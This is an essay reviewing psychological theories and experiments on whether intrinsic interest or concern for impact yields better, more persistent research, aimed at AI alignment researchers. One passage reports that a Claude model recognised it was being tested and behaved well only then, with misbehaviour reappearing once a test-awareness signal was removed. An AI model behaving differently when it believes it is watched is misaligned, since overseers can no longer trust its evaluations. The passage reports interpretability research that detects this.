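# Intrinsic Interest and Impact as Motives for Research: Effects on Quality and Persistence

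## The question, and what counts as good research

People do research because a problem absorbs them, because they expect the answer to do good, or, most often, for a mixture of both reasons. Psychologists and economists have studied how such motives affect the quality of people's work and how long they keep at it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, ask the same question about themselves, since many of them chose the field to help prevent harm.

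Two researchers on the same alignment project both want to know why a language model makes up facts about people it has no information about. The first finds neural networks fascinating and would study them even if the outcome didn't matter. The second is indifferent to them and works on the project because she fears what future AI systems will do. If they have the same training, computers and supervisor, whose work will be deeper after three years?

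It is easy to argue that either interest or impact is the better motive. A researcher motivated by interest will chase an odd result in her free time out of curiosity, but may end up with an elegant theory of something unimportant. One motivated by impact will keep asking whether the result matters, which could save her a wasted year or make her drop an idea just before it succeeds. Alignment researchers disagree about which of the two a team should hire.

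### The two motives

Intrinsic interest means wanting to do an activity because the activity itself is absorbing or enjoyable. The impact motive means wanting to do it because of the good one expects its results to do in the world. A researcher's reaction to bad news can show which motive she has. If she is driven by intrinsic interest, she carries on even after learning that nobody will ever use her results. If she is driven by impact, she is relieved to learn that another lab has just solved her problem, and she looks for the next one.

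The Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle* gives an example of intrinsic interest in its profile of Fel, an interpretability researcher who tries to work out what goes on inside large AI vision models. He prefers to call them a "glass box" rather than the usual "black box", because all the numbers are there to look at: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." He probably has other motives too, but we can't learn what they are from a profile like this.

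The best data on how researchers combine the two motives come from Sauermann and Cohen's *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), which used a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates in science and engineering who did research and development in private firms. They rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge had the highest average, 3.75. Contribution to society had the lowest, but it was still 3.25. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.32, so people who cared more about one tended to care somewhat more about the other, with no sign of a trade-off.

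I would not rely on the exact figures, because the scale is crude. At least half the respondents gave challenge the top mark, so the scale can't distinguish mild interest from obsession. The survey also asked what people want from a job in general, which is different from why they are working on a particular problem at a given time.

"Contribution to society" is related to the impact motive but not identical to it. The same is true of prosocial motivation, psychologists' term for the wish to benefit other people, which is the closest thing to the impact motive that they regularly measure. A nurse's wish to help the patient in front of her and an alignment researcher's wish to prevent a disaster that may never come are both prosocial, but they may not feel much alike from day to day. Sauermann and Cohen classed the wish to benefit society as partly intrinsic and partly extrinsic (aimed at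 a benefit separate from the work itself). Self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of motivation, classifies such cases by how far a person experiences an action as their own.

### Motive and method

Backchaining means choosing what to do by reasoning backwards from a goal, such as safe advanced AI, to the work needed now. In curiosity-driven research, researchers choose questions because they are interesting, even if they have no clear path to an application. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, described practical versions of both in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), calling them "focused" and "exploratory" projects.

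Their example of a focused project began with a broad aim, to control what a model learns during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Sometimes the training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that let a capable model work out that it is in training. The intermediate goal was therefore to control fine-tuning with the cue still present. This led to a task small enough to attempt on today's models, which was to train on data in which every example contains the cue and, without changing the data, prevent the model from learning it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, who ran the project, kept the aim and the task fixed but changed nearly everything else. Several methods failed before they found one that worked, which was to block the parts of the model's internal activity that correspond to the unwanted concept.

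The curiosity-driven example started from a vague question about chatbots, "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a model plays when it answers users. Christina Lu led the project, with Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic as mentor. The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then happened to find a single direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to track how far the model was playing that character. Practical questions came up only afterward, such as whether keeping the model in character makes it harder to trick into misbehaving. The DeepMind team commented that the project might not have led to anything if Lu's group had looked for practical tasks from the start.

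Researchers' motives often don't predict which of these methods they use, so worried people don't always backchain and fascinated people don't always wander. The DeepMind team say that their main priority is for AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) to go well, which is a clear statement of the impact motive, yet they recommend following curiosity, within limits, as a way to find work that has impact. They advise starting in a setting that is likely to matter, exploring freely for a period fixed in advance (they aim for two weeks), and then looking for an objective test of whatever turned up. If a researcher can't find a test after an honest effort, they advise moving on.

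The reverse combination, backchaining out of interest, exists too. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a talk that answered the DeepMind post, described how Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification in 1609. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles off and had his salary doubled. Then he turned the instrument on the sky, though, as Bau tells it, he had no practical reason to. A reader objected that this was hardly idle curiosity, because Galileo had long wrestled with the great disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would bear on them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph to include the argument over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. I find the corrected version more useful because it shows Galileo doing something close to backchaining, reasoning back from a question he badly wanted settled, with no practical use in view.

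The distinction matters for interpreting evidence. Suppose an alignment researcher picks her projects by backchaining and after a year can hardly bring herself to work. Perhaps the desire for impact is a poor source of motivation. Or perhaps the method gave her no say in what to work on, and someone fascinated by the subject would have lost motivation just as fast under the same conditions. We couldn't tell which explanation was right from her case alone.

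### The parts of research quality

"Better research" also needs defining. *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality* (Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues, 2019) reviews the literature on what researchers count as good work, back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi in the 1960s, and finds three recurring attributes: originality, reliability, and value or usefulness. For comparing motives, it helps to divide these attributes a little further.

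- Depth is how far the work explains why something happens, and how many further cases the explanation covers.
- Originality is newness in the question, the method or the finding.
- Correctness is whether the conclusions are true. Evaluators usually speak of rigour, which *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on automated scoring, explains as enough care to reduce the chance of false conclusions.
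- Usefulness is what other people can do with the result, inside science or outside it.
- Quantity is how much a person produces.
- Persistence is continuing at a task or in a line of work when free to stop. Depending on the study, the unit is minutes, months or years.

Research can be very useful without being especially deep. For example, when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and misbehaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8%. The DeepMind team point out that Lindsey's team had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

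Persistence can also be a misleading sign of good research. The same DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's activity into readable pieces. They now think they progressed much more slowly than they could have, because they were improving technical scores that nobody knew how to interpret. A study that measured persistence by months spent on a topic would have counted that time in their favor.

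### What the stand-ins miss

Hardly any study measures these parts directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and a result about motives can depend on which one they picked.

Citations are the most common measure of research quality. Scientists are assumed to cite what influenced them, so a citation count should measure influence. In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) accept that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but find no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) describes them as imperfect indicators in most fields and useless in some of the arts and humanities. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* criticises committees' reliance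 on citation-based journal rankings, which measure impact but not credibility. For the two researchers in the example, citations would give some indication of how useful their work was to other scientists, but very little of who was right.

Patents are a suitable measure in industry, where Sauermann and Cohen used them, but they are unevenly distributed. Over five years, 40% of the respondents had applied for none and 30% for more than three. Managers may get their names on their subordinates' applications, and work under a defence contract may not appear in the record. Counting only the patents that a firm licensed or turned into a product comes closer to measuring usefulness, but that count also depends on the firm's strategy and takes years to become available. Neither count covers research that nobody would think of patenting.

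Experiments on creativity often use judges' ratings, which can capture originality and even depth because someone who knows the subject looks at the work itself. But judges bring their own ideas of quality. A large survey in *The plurality and contexts of research quality notions* (Langfeldt and Steffy, 2025) found that researchers at institutes were more likely than those at universities to name societal impact as a mark of the best research. Polanyi counted "the intrinsic interest of the subject-matter" as part of scientific value, and I suspect many judges do the same without noticing. If so, people who choose interesting problems will score well partly because judges find the problems interesting too, regardless of how good the thinking is.

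Time spent is a good measure of persistence when people are free to stop, as when an experimenter leaves someone alone with a puzzle and other things to do. Hours at a salaried job are less informative. In Sauermann and Cohen's data, 29% of respondents reported exactly 40 hours a week, which looks more like a default answer than a measurement. Taking hours into account also hardly changed the link between people's motives and their patents. Sauermann and Cohen concluded that motives work mainly through what they call the character of effort, such as which projects a person picks or how intensely they think. They reached this conclusion largely by elimination, without directly measuring anyone's thinking, so it is only a reasonable inference. Still, it suggests that a study that records only hours may miss the main way motives affect research.

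### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on this question can do something the others can't. A theory of motivation explains why interest or impact should matter, so we can use it to make predictions about cases nobody has tested, including most of alignment research. Experiments can show cause because they randomly assign who gets the reward or the reason to help, but they are short and often use students doing puzzles. Studies that follow employees, cadets or volunteers can show whether a difference in motive still matters months or years later, when the novelty has gone and people have had real chances to quit.

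Surveys and grant records of working scientists measure real research, but they are weak evidence of cause, because success may increase interest as easily as the reverse. Sauermann and Cohen tried to guard against this by using motives from 2001 and patents from 2003, and by checking that motives were stable (77% gave intellectual challenge the same score both times). That helps, though an unmeasured factor such as talent could still affect both motives and patents. Finally, some alignment researchers have written about their own working lives. These accounts are few, and people with a dramatic story are more likely to write one, but they are the only sources that describe first-hand what happens to someone who picks problems purely because they matter to a plan for preventing disaster.

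## What theories of motivation predict for interest and for impact

Theories of motivation make conflicting predictions about whether researchers driven by interest or by concern for impact will do deeper work or persist longer. Self-determination theory bases its predictions on three psychological needs. A rival account bases them on how closely a person connects an activity with its goal. Temporal motivation theory predicts that motivation weakens when the payoff is unlikely or far away.

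### Three needs

In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) start from three psychological needs that they consider innate. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the feeling that one can master things and improve. Relatedness is connection with other people. By "need" they mean something people must have to stay psychologically healthy, whether or not they say they value it.

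People rarely set out to satisfy these needs. In Deci and Ryan's example, a man sits down at the piano and becomes absorbed in a piece of music. He plays because he likes the music, with no thought of feeling competent. But he wouldn't enjoy it if someone had forced him to play, or if the piece were too hard for him.

Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, point out that a person with no alternatives can still act autonomously if she finds the activity interesting or willingly accepts its value. A choice between two things she doesn't want gives her little autonomy. So a researcher whose supervisor hands her a project chosen by backchaining may still feel that the work is hers if she accepts the reasoning behind it.

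People working toward a distant good have a harder time feeling competent, because a sense of competence grows best with feedback and challenges at the right level. A researcher who wonders why a model made up a fact can often test a guess the same afternoon, but one who wants to prevent a disaster gets no comparable feedback. When people don't believe they can affect an outcome, Deci and Ryan expect amotivation, a state in which they no longer intend to act. On this account, a researcher can care intensely about preventing a catastrophe and still stop working because she can't see how her work would change the odds.

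### From pressure to interest

Many psychologists once treated extrinsic motivation as the enemy of interest. Deci and Ryan argued instead that people can take a reason that came from outside and make it their own, to a greater or lesser degree. They arranged the results on a continuum, from the most controlled motivation to the most autonomous:

- With external motivation, a person acts to get a reward or avoid a punishment that other people control. Deci and Ryan expect the behaviour to fade once the reward or threat goes.
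- With introjected motivation, she rewards and punishes herself, through pride, guilt or shame. This should last longer, but it remains unstable.
- With identified motivation, she accepts that the activity matters. Deci and Ryan expect better persistence here, along with more commitment and better performance.
- With integrated motivation, the activity also fits her other values and her sense of who she is. This is the most autonomous form of extrinsic motivation.
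- With intrinsic motivation, she acts because the activity is interesting or enjoyable.

The first two types make up controlled motivation and the other three autonomous motivation. People don't move through the continuum step by step. Deci and Ryan say that a fully accepted reason usually remains extrinsic, because the person still acts for the sake of a result. A researcher may come to fully agree that safety testing matters without ever enjoying it.

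The impact motive can fall at different points on this continuum. It is always extrinsic, because it aims at a result. But it is identified in a researcher who has thought about the case for her work and agrees with it, and introjected in one who would feel ashamed to do anything else, though both might say "I work on this because it matters."

Effort doesn't reveal the difference either. Deci and Ryan describe a 1989 study by Ryan and Connell of children's reasons for doing schoolwork. Children with introjected reasons and children with identified reasons both said they tried hard, and parents described both groups as motivated. But introjected reasons were associated with anxiety and coping badly after failure, while identified reasons were associated with enjoyment and coping actively. The study was correlational and wasn't about research, but if the pattern carries over, a supervisor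 might not notice the difference until an important experiment fails.

A 1994 laboratory experiment by Deci, Eghrari, Patrick and Leone came closer to showing how people end up with one type or the other. Participants did a boring task. The experimenters varied whether they gave a good reason for it, whether they admitted that it was boring, and whether they stressed choice over control. They then left participants free to continue or do something else. Each of the three supports made people continue more. With at least two supports, those who continued most also tended to value the task, enjoy it and feel free while doing it. With one or none, those who continued most felt less free and enjoyed it less, which Deci and Ryan read as a sign of introjection. So a supervisor who only explains why dull work is important may keep a new researcher at it, but she may be working from guilt.

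### Five reasons for one project

Suppose a team works on oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The team is testing whether a weaker model can help people find mistakes in a stronger model's answers. Five team members each have a different main reason for working on the project.

Ren (2024), in *Modeling college EFL teachers’ intentions to conduct academic research*, asked 271 college teachers of English in China to rate statements about why they did research, such as to avoid punishment by the university, to avoid feeling guilty, because it fit their values, or because they enjoyed exploring. The table adapts these statements to the oversight project and applies the theory to two setbacks, one where the project turns into months of labelling answers and one where new results suggest that the method won't work on more capable models.

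| Main reason | Type | If the work turns dull | If the rationale weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My contract pays for it." | External | Stays while the contract lasts, doing what it requires | Stays while the contract lasts |
| "I'd feel guilty working on anything else." | Introjected | Stays, under strain | May stay anyway, since guilt can outlast the argument that produced it |
| "People will need a way to check these systems." | Identified | Stays, because the value never depended on enjoyment | Loses the reason to continue and looks for a better project |
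| "Making power answerable is what my whole career is about." | Integrated | Stays, with the least inner conflict | Leaves the method but keeps the aim |
| "I want to know how a weak judge can catch a strong one out." | Intrinsic | Drifts toward a more interesting question | Stays, because usefulness wasn't the reason |

Deci and Ryan predict how well each type of motivation lasts in general. The entries for the two kinds of trouble are inferences from their definitions, and no experiment supports them.

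If the inferences are right, boredom threatens intrinsic interest, while doubt about the work threatens endorsed impact. A researcher with both motives would have one left in either case, and Ryan and Deci note that most deliberate actions have several motives at once. But persisting isn't always good. When the method has stopped making sense, a researcher motivated by endorsed impact rightly leaves the project, while a colleague motivated by interest may work on it for another year.

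People are also harder to sort into these types than the table suggests. Ren counted "I conduct research for the promotion of my professional title" as an autonomous motive, apparently because someone can accept the value of a career. But a teacher who wants the pay rise could just as well give the same answer, and that motive would be external.

### What people aim for

The continuum in self-determination theory describes why a person pursues a goal. Deci and Ryan hold that the goal's content also matters, because some goals satisfy the three needs better than others. *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019), a history of the theory, treats people's life goals as a separate line of research.

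The theory's "intrinsic goals" include personal growth, close relationships and contributing to the community. Fishbach and Woolley's review *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, which is critical of this approach, contrasts them with external goals such as status and money. Despite the similar names, an intrinsic goal is different from intrinsic motivation. A researcher who wants to protect people from dangerous AI has the intrinsic goal of contributing to the community, but her motivation is extrinsic because she does the work for its result. If guilt drives her, her motivation is also controlled.

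Both claims apply to her. The content of her goal should give her greater well-being than a colleague who wants to be famous, but her guilt should reduce it. The theory also gives a reason to doubt that contributing to humanity as a whole improves well-being as much as contributing to a neighbourhood. A goal's content is supposed to help by satisfying the needs of the person pursuing it, and someone who runs a food bank meets the people she feeds, while the people an alignment researcher hopes to protect may never learn that they were in danger.

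### When doing the work feels like reaching the goal

*A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) defines an activity as intrinsically motivating to the degree that a person sees it as its own end, which it calls means-ends fusion. The definition does not list particular needs or goals. Someone strolling in the park may not know what to answer if asked why, because she is there for the stroll itself. If she crosses the same park to get to work, the walk is a means, and she watches the time.

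Fishbach and Woolley use two examples to argue that the content of a motive, such as curiosity or money, doesn't determine whether the motivation is intrinsic. A traveller who gets vaccinated before a trip is acting out of curiosity about a foreign country, but the injection is not an end in itself. A gambler pursues money, the standard example of an external reward, yet winning it is so closely tied to rolling the dice that gambling absorbs him.

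It follows that the wish to do good can be fully intrinsic too. A tutor who watches a pupil solve an equation for the first time reaches her goal while she is doing the work. For averting a catastrophe, all four of the conditions that Kruglanski and colleagues list as sources of fusion are weak:

- People link an activity with a goal more strongly when each is tied only to the other. Many activities might help avert an AI catastrophe, from lobbying to computer security, and a day of labelling answers also serves the researcher's salary and her publication record.
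- Repeated success strengthens the link. A catastrophe that doesn't happen gives no such experience, because she can't tell whether her work made the difference.
- The activity and the goal fuse more easily when they resemble each other. Investigating a model resembles understanding it, but debugging code at eleven at night has little in common with protecting humanity.
- Fusion is stronger when the goal arrives soon, and strongest when it arrives during the activity itself.

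An experiment that Fishbach and Woolley describe provides some evidence on the last condition. Paid participants read an excerpt from a book, and those who expected their money immediately enjoyed the reading more and found it more interesting than those who expected a bonus in a month. They were also more likely to continue reading in their free time. Both groups read the same text, so the timing of an outside reward changed how interesting it seemed.

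Woolley et al. (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, tested the idea over a longer period. They recruited 2,000 Americans who had made a New Year's resolution and surveyed them up to four times during the year. Only 577 answered every survey. People who rated their resolution as more enjoyable and engaging reported sticking to it better at the next survey, though the effects were modest (standardised coefficients of 0.22 in the first interval and 0.08 in the last). Ratings of how important, useful and life-changing the resolution was had no significant effect. Yet when Woolley et al. asked a separate group why they would make a resolution, 90% chose its long-run importance over enjoyment in the moment. Perhaps people choose goals for their importance but stick to the ones they enjoy. For alignment, that would mean that people enter the field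 because they fear disaster, but whether they are still there five years later depends on how interesting they find the work.

This is a problem for self-determination theory. Someone who calls her resolution important seems to have identified motivation, which ought to last. A defender could reply that the question doesn't separate people who endorse a goal from people who feel guilty about it. She could also reply that almost everyone rated importance highly (the average was 6.27 out of 7), so the ratings varied too little to predict much. Woolley et al. answered the second objection, but not the first, with a smaller study of Chinese participants. Enjoyment remained the better predictor in that study after they equalised the spread of the two ratings. Most of the resolutions also concerned a person's own health or money, so the study provides little evidence about the wish to help others.

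Fishbach and Woolley don't recommend working for a single reason. An activity with too few goals may not seem worth doing, and adding one often increases motivation as long as it doesn't change what the activity means to the person. The extra goal becomes a problem when it displaces the original one. A researcher who has always enjoyed taking models apart could start to see it as her duty to humanity and find that it feels like a job.

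### Discounting a distant payoff

Temporal motivation theory explains the weakness of distant goals with arithmetic. In 2006 Steel and König, in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, combined four older theories into one. In a simple form, their formula is

$$\text{motivation} = \frac{\text{expectancy} \times \text{value}}{1 + \text{impulsiveness} \times \text{delay}}$$

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks it is that the action will produce the outcome. Value is how much she would like the outcome, and delay is how long she must wait for it. Impulsiveness is how much waiting reduces her motivation. Steel and König write a constant, Z, in place of the 1 in this version, which keeps motivation from becoming infinite when the delay is zero. The theory predicts that people do whatever they are most motivated to do at the moment of choice.

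The following numbers are made up, with impulsiveness set at 1 per year for every row.

| Possible payoff | Value | Chance | Delay | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to avert a catastrophe | 1,000 | 1% | 10 years | 0.9 |
| Finding something interesting | 5 | 80% | 1 day | 4.0 |
| A result that another team uses | 20 | 50% | 3 months | 8.0 |

Without the delay, averting the catastrophe would motivate the researcher more than the interesting finding, since 1% of 1,000 is 10 and 80% of 5 is 4. The ten-year wait divides the 10 by 11, leaving about 0.9. On an ordinary morning she therefore opens the interesting problem first, though she still values averting the catastrophe 200 times as much.

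The two scores would tie if she put her chance of helping at 4.4% instead of 1%, or if her impulsiveness were 0.15 instead of 1. If she came to expect the catastrophe in three years, the score for averting it would rise from 0.9 to 2.5. The formula therefore predicts that researchers who expect dangerous AI soon will find impact more motivating day to day than equally worried colleagues who expect it later, unless the shorter time also makes them think they are less likely to help.

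It also implies that people's preferences will shift toward immediate rewards as those rewards get closer. Steel and König give the example of an employee who intends to save a bonus but spends it when it arrives. With the numbers above, moving both payoffs ten years further into the future gives the catastrophe 0.48 and the interesting finding 0.36. So a student planning a career may sincerely choose impact, then find years later that she keeps putting off the important work for whatever interests her at the moment.

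Steel and König illustrate procrastination with three imaginary students whose essay is due on 15 December. Anne starts on 29 November. Betty and Colin both start on 5 December, Betty because she has less confidence and cares less about grades, and Colin because he is the most impulsive of the three, though he wants a good grade even more than Anne does. Encouragement that would help Betty might therefore do nothing for Colin. All three eventually start because the deadline is approaching. An alignment researcher doesn't know her deadline, so she can't count on a surge of effort at the end.

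The simple formula omits several factors, some of which favour impact. In the full version, people overweight small probabilities, so a 1% chance may feel larger than it is. The full version also counts losses separately, and people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, which matters if averting a catastrophe feels like avoiding a loss. But value grows more slowly than the size of the outcome, so saving a million people doesn't feel a million times better than saving one. The effect of delay on losses is unsettled. Steel and König cite research suggesting that people discount delayed losses less steeply than delayed gains, but they expect the opposite.

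The last row of the table shows the remedy the theory suggests, which is to set a nearer goal before the distant one. Steel and König give the example of a hypothetical worker whose 90-day project competes with constant temptations. With only the final goal, she spends 15 days on the project. When it is divided into three subgoals, each worth 80% as much to her as the whole, she spends 30. They expect a limit to this, since very small subgoals are too easy to be satisfying.

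The objective tests that Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends for exploratory projects could serve as such subgoals, although the team proposes them to check whether a finding is real. Fishbach and Woolley give a reason for caution, citing experiments in which people who counted the steps they walked or the pages they coloured enjoyed the activity less because counting made it feel like work.

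### Interest and creativity

These theories are mainly about whether people act and persist, but the psychologist Teresa Amabile's intrinsic motivation principle is about the quality of their work. In its early form, it held that people are most creative when driven by interest and enjoyment, and that extrinsic motivation harms creativity. Someone absorbed in a problem is more willing to explore than someone working for an outside reward, who has reason to take the quickest acceptable approach. Finding an unexpected solution often requires that exploration.

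In the 1990s Amabile revised her view of extrinsic motivation. She still held that it harms creativity when it feels controlling, but she allowed that outside motives can help when they give people useful information about their work or enable them to do it better, especially if they were strongly interested to begin with. A prize that dictates the method would count as controlling, while a grant that lets a researcher pursue her own question would count as enabling. Amabile also thought such support was likely to be more useful in the laborious parts of a project than in the search for ideas.

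Fishbach and Woolley cite Amabile's work as part of the evidence that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are independent, so a person can have high levels of both. Many of the industrial scientists Sauermann and Cohen studied did.

Under Amabile's revised principle, the effect of an impact motive depends on its form. Wanting a method that actually protects people could improve a researcher's work by helping her see which flaws matter. Feeling that every hour must count could stop her from trying the odd idea that would have solved the problem. The principle is about creativity, so it does not predict whether the impact motive makes a researcher more careful about being right.

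### Where the predictions differ

- Self-determination theory predicts that a researcher who endorses the purpose of dull work will keep at it. From means-ends fusion one would expect her to struggle unless she gets something from the work while doing it. In temporal motivation theory it depends on how near, likely and valuable the payoff is.
- Adding an impact reason to work that someone already enjoys should do no harm under self-determination theory if she feels no pressure. Under means-ends fusion it can weaken her interest even without pressure, by changing what the work means to her. Temporal motivation theory simply adds another payoff, so motivation should rise. Experiments on the undermining effect bear directly on this disagreement.
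- Guilt is a poor motive in self-determination theory, because it is controlling. In temporal motivation theory, relief from guilt is a reward that comes immediately, so it should produce a lot of effort in the short run. Fishbach and Woolley even allow that someone who feels relief while working can be intrinsically motivated.
- The distance of the goal matters in itself for both temporal motivation theory and means-ends fusion. In self-determination theory it matters only indirectly, for example if a long wait makes a researcher feel ineffective.
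- If the chance of success falls by half, temporal motivation theory in its simple form predicts that the pull of the impact payoff falls by half as well. Self-determination theory predicts a sharper break, at the point where the researcher stops believing that she can affect the outcome.
- Frequent milestones should help under temporal motivation theory. Under self-determination theory they help if they work as feedback and hurt if they feel like surveillance.
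- On originality, Amabile's principle favours the interested researcher, with impact as a support. Temporal motivation theory has no separate term for originality, so it predicts which project she will work on and when, but not how inventive she will be.

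## Experiments that attach an outside payoff to an interesting activity

The undermining effect is the loss of interest in an activity after someone attaches an outside reward or pressure to it. In a typical experiment, people do something enjoyable, such as a puzzle, and the experimenter offers a reward to only some of them. Everyone then has a free period, and the experimenter times how long each person goes back to the puzzle. Psychologists take this time as a measure of intrinsic interest because nobody is rewarded for it.

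Deci used this design in 1971 with college students and a three-dimensional puzzle. He paid one group for solving it and later stopped paying. Those students then spent less of their free time on the puzzle than they had before he offered money, while the students he never paid stayed interested.

Fishbach and Woolley describe a 1973 experiment in which Lepper, Greene and Nisbett gave children who liked drawing a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. Later, when the children no longer expected an award, they were much less likely to draw.

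Interest can also fall when the payoff is another activity rather than a prize. *Motivation and Creativity* (Amabile, 1985) describes a 1982 study in which Lepper and colleagues let children do one art activity as the means of earning a turn at another. The children were afterwards less interested in whichever activity had been presented as the means. Fishbach and Woolley describe a 1995 study by Higgins and colleagues, who gave children a booklet that combined two fun activities, reading and colouring, with no reward for doing either. The children enjoyed the booklet, but they were less interested in the reading when the researchers took out the colouring, and less interested in the colouring when the researchers took out the reading.

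### How much interest people lose

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They grouped rewards by what a person must do to get them and measured the results in *d*, the difference in standard deviations between the average rewarded and the average unrewarded person.

| Reward for | Their term | Effect on free time spent on the task | Effect on stated interest |
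|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task at all | Engagement-contingent | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finishing it | Completion-contingent | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing it well | Performance-contingent | −0.28 | Not significant |

If free time spent on the task follows a bell curve, a *d* of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less time on it than about 66% of unrewarded people did. Praise, however, increased interest. Self-determination theory can explain why rewards for doing well reduced interest the least, since people also learn from these rewards that they are good at the task.

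In the last two columns, rewarded people behaved as if they had lost interest, but their own ratings showed much less of a loss. They may not have noticed the change, or free time may measure something besides interest. Fishbach and Woolley cite a 2017 study by Goswami and Urminsky in which people took a new bonus as a sign that they had done enough and deserved a break. Their effort soon recovered. An experimenter who measures free time only in the first few minutes after a reward ends could mistake such a break for a lasting loss of interest.

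### The dispute over rewards

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had combined much of the same literature in 1994 and concluded that the negative effects of rewards were limited and easy to prevent in practice. In 1996, three groups of critics, including Ryan and Deci, replied that the pair had asked the wrong questions, excluded critical experiments and omitted important circumstances that change the size of the effect. Cameron and Pierce answered that they had included all the relevant studies and had examined more kinds of reward than earlier reviewers.

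The argument about moderators matters most for research. Suppose a payment makes people 0.3 standard deviations more keen on a dull task and 0.3 less keen on an interesting one. A reviewer who averages the two results finds no effect, which might satisfy a school that pays children to do worksheets. But someone deciding whether to add a bonus to work that people already love needs only the effect on interesting tasks.

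Neither side persuaded the other. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. The same year, Cameron, Banko and Pierce published *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. Cameron and Pierce had already accepted in 1994 that rewards sometimes do harm, so the two sides were arguing largely about how often this happens, as the word "pervasive" suggests.

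Fishbach and Woolley, reviewing the field two decades later, accept that rewards can undermine interest, but only under certain conditions. They argue that rewards rarely reduce interest at work, because people expect to be paid there, and that failing to pay someone who expects it can also reduce interest. Rewards are more likely to reduce interest when the task is unfamiliar, the person is a child, or the payment breaks a social norm. Hossain and Li found in 2014 that a small payment reduced interest in a task when they called it a favour, but not when they called it additional work. Larger payments did not reduce interest under either description. Fishbach and Woolley admit that they can't yet say exactly when adding another reason to do an activity reduces interest in it.

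By this account, an alignment researcher's salary should do little harm to her interest, but a bonus for each finding on a project she began out of curiosity would be riskier.

### Reasons for writing a poem

All of these studies measured how long people kept going, and most used actual rewards. Amabile asked whether outside reasons could make the work itself worse, even without a reward.

She recruited 72 young writers, most of them students of English or creative writing in the Boston area. Each wrote a short poem about snow and read a short story. One group of 24 then spent five minutes ranking seven inside reasons for writing by personal importance, such as liking to play with words. Another group of 23 ranked seven outside reasons, such as having heard that one bestseller can make an author financially secure. The 25 writers in the control group ranked nothing. Everyone then wrote a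 poem about laughter. Twelve poets, working separately, rated the creativity of all the poems on a 40-point scale. The averages were:

| Group | Poem before (snow) | Poem after (laughter) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked outside reasons | 18.19 | 15.74 |
| Ranked inside reasons | 18.76 | 19.88 |
| Ranked nothing | 18.18 | 18.78 |

The fall was statistically significant only among the writers who ranked outside reasons. Amabile suggested that the inside reasons had little effect because these writers already wrote for pleasure.

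Her test statistics imply that the outside-reasons group ended about 0.66 standard deviations below the control group. This is larger than the average effect of any of the three types of reward in the 1999 table, but the true figure could be much smaller. A study with so few writers can detect only large effects, so it is likely to overestimate any effect it finds.

Two earlier experiments support her method, but not her result about quality. In 1975, Salancik asked housewives to rank reasons for saving energy, and in 1980, Seligman, Fazio and Zanna asked dating couples to rank reasons for seeing their partners. In both experiments, those who ranked outside reasons were less committed afterwards.

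In Amabile's other experiments, people who expected an evaluation produced less creative work on both artistic and verbal tasks. This is evidence for an effect on quality, but evaluation could harm creativity by making people nervous, whatever their motives. Studies that measure people's existing interest, without trying to change it, have given mixed results. Some found that interested people are more creative, while Dewett (2007) and Perry-Smith (2006) found a weak link or none. The result from the 23 writers who ranked outside reasons is therefore weak evidence on its own, although the experiment was carefully designed and the judges agreed well with one another.

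Amabile thought the harm might come from seeing one's writing as a means to an end. If she was right, the impact motive should harm creativity too, because it also makes the work a means. But all seven outside reasons concerned money, a career, recognition, or the approval of teachers and parents, and none concerned a poem's effect on its readers. The writers' worry about being judged could explain the result equally well, and a writer who wants to comfort the bereaved may not have that worry. A fourth group that ranked reasons about affecting readers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

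### Thinking about the purpose while doing the work

Backchaining requires a researcher to think about what her work is for. Fishbach and Choi (2012), in *When thinking about goals undermines goal pursuit*, tested how such thoughts affect people exercising on a treadmill, folding origami, flossing their teeth or practising yoga. Thinking about what the activity would achieve increased people's intention to do it but reduced how long they persisted.

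They explained both effects with one mechanism. Thinking about an activity's purpose makes it seem more valuable but also makes it less pleasant to do. People who are planning mostly notice the value, and people who are doing the activity mostly notice the experience. Other experiments, some of which asked people to review jokes, support the idea that people's focus shifts in this way. According to the British Psychological Society's *Our shifting motivations*, people thought the pleasure of an activity mattered more while they were doing it than before or afterwards.

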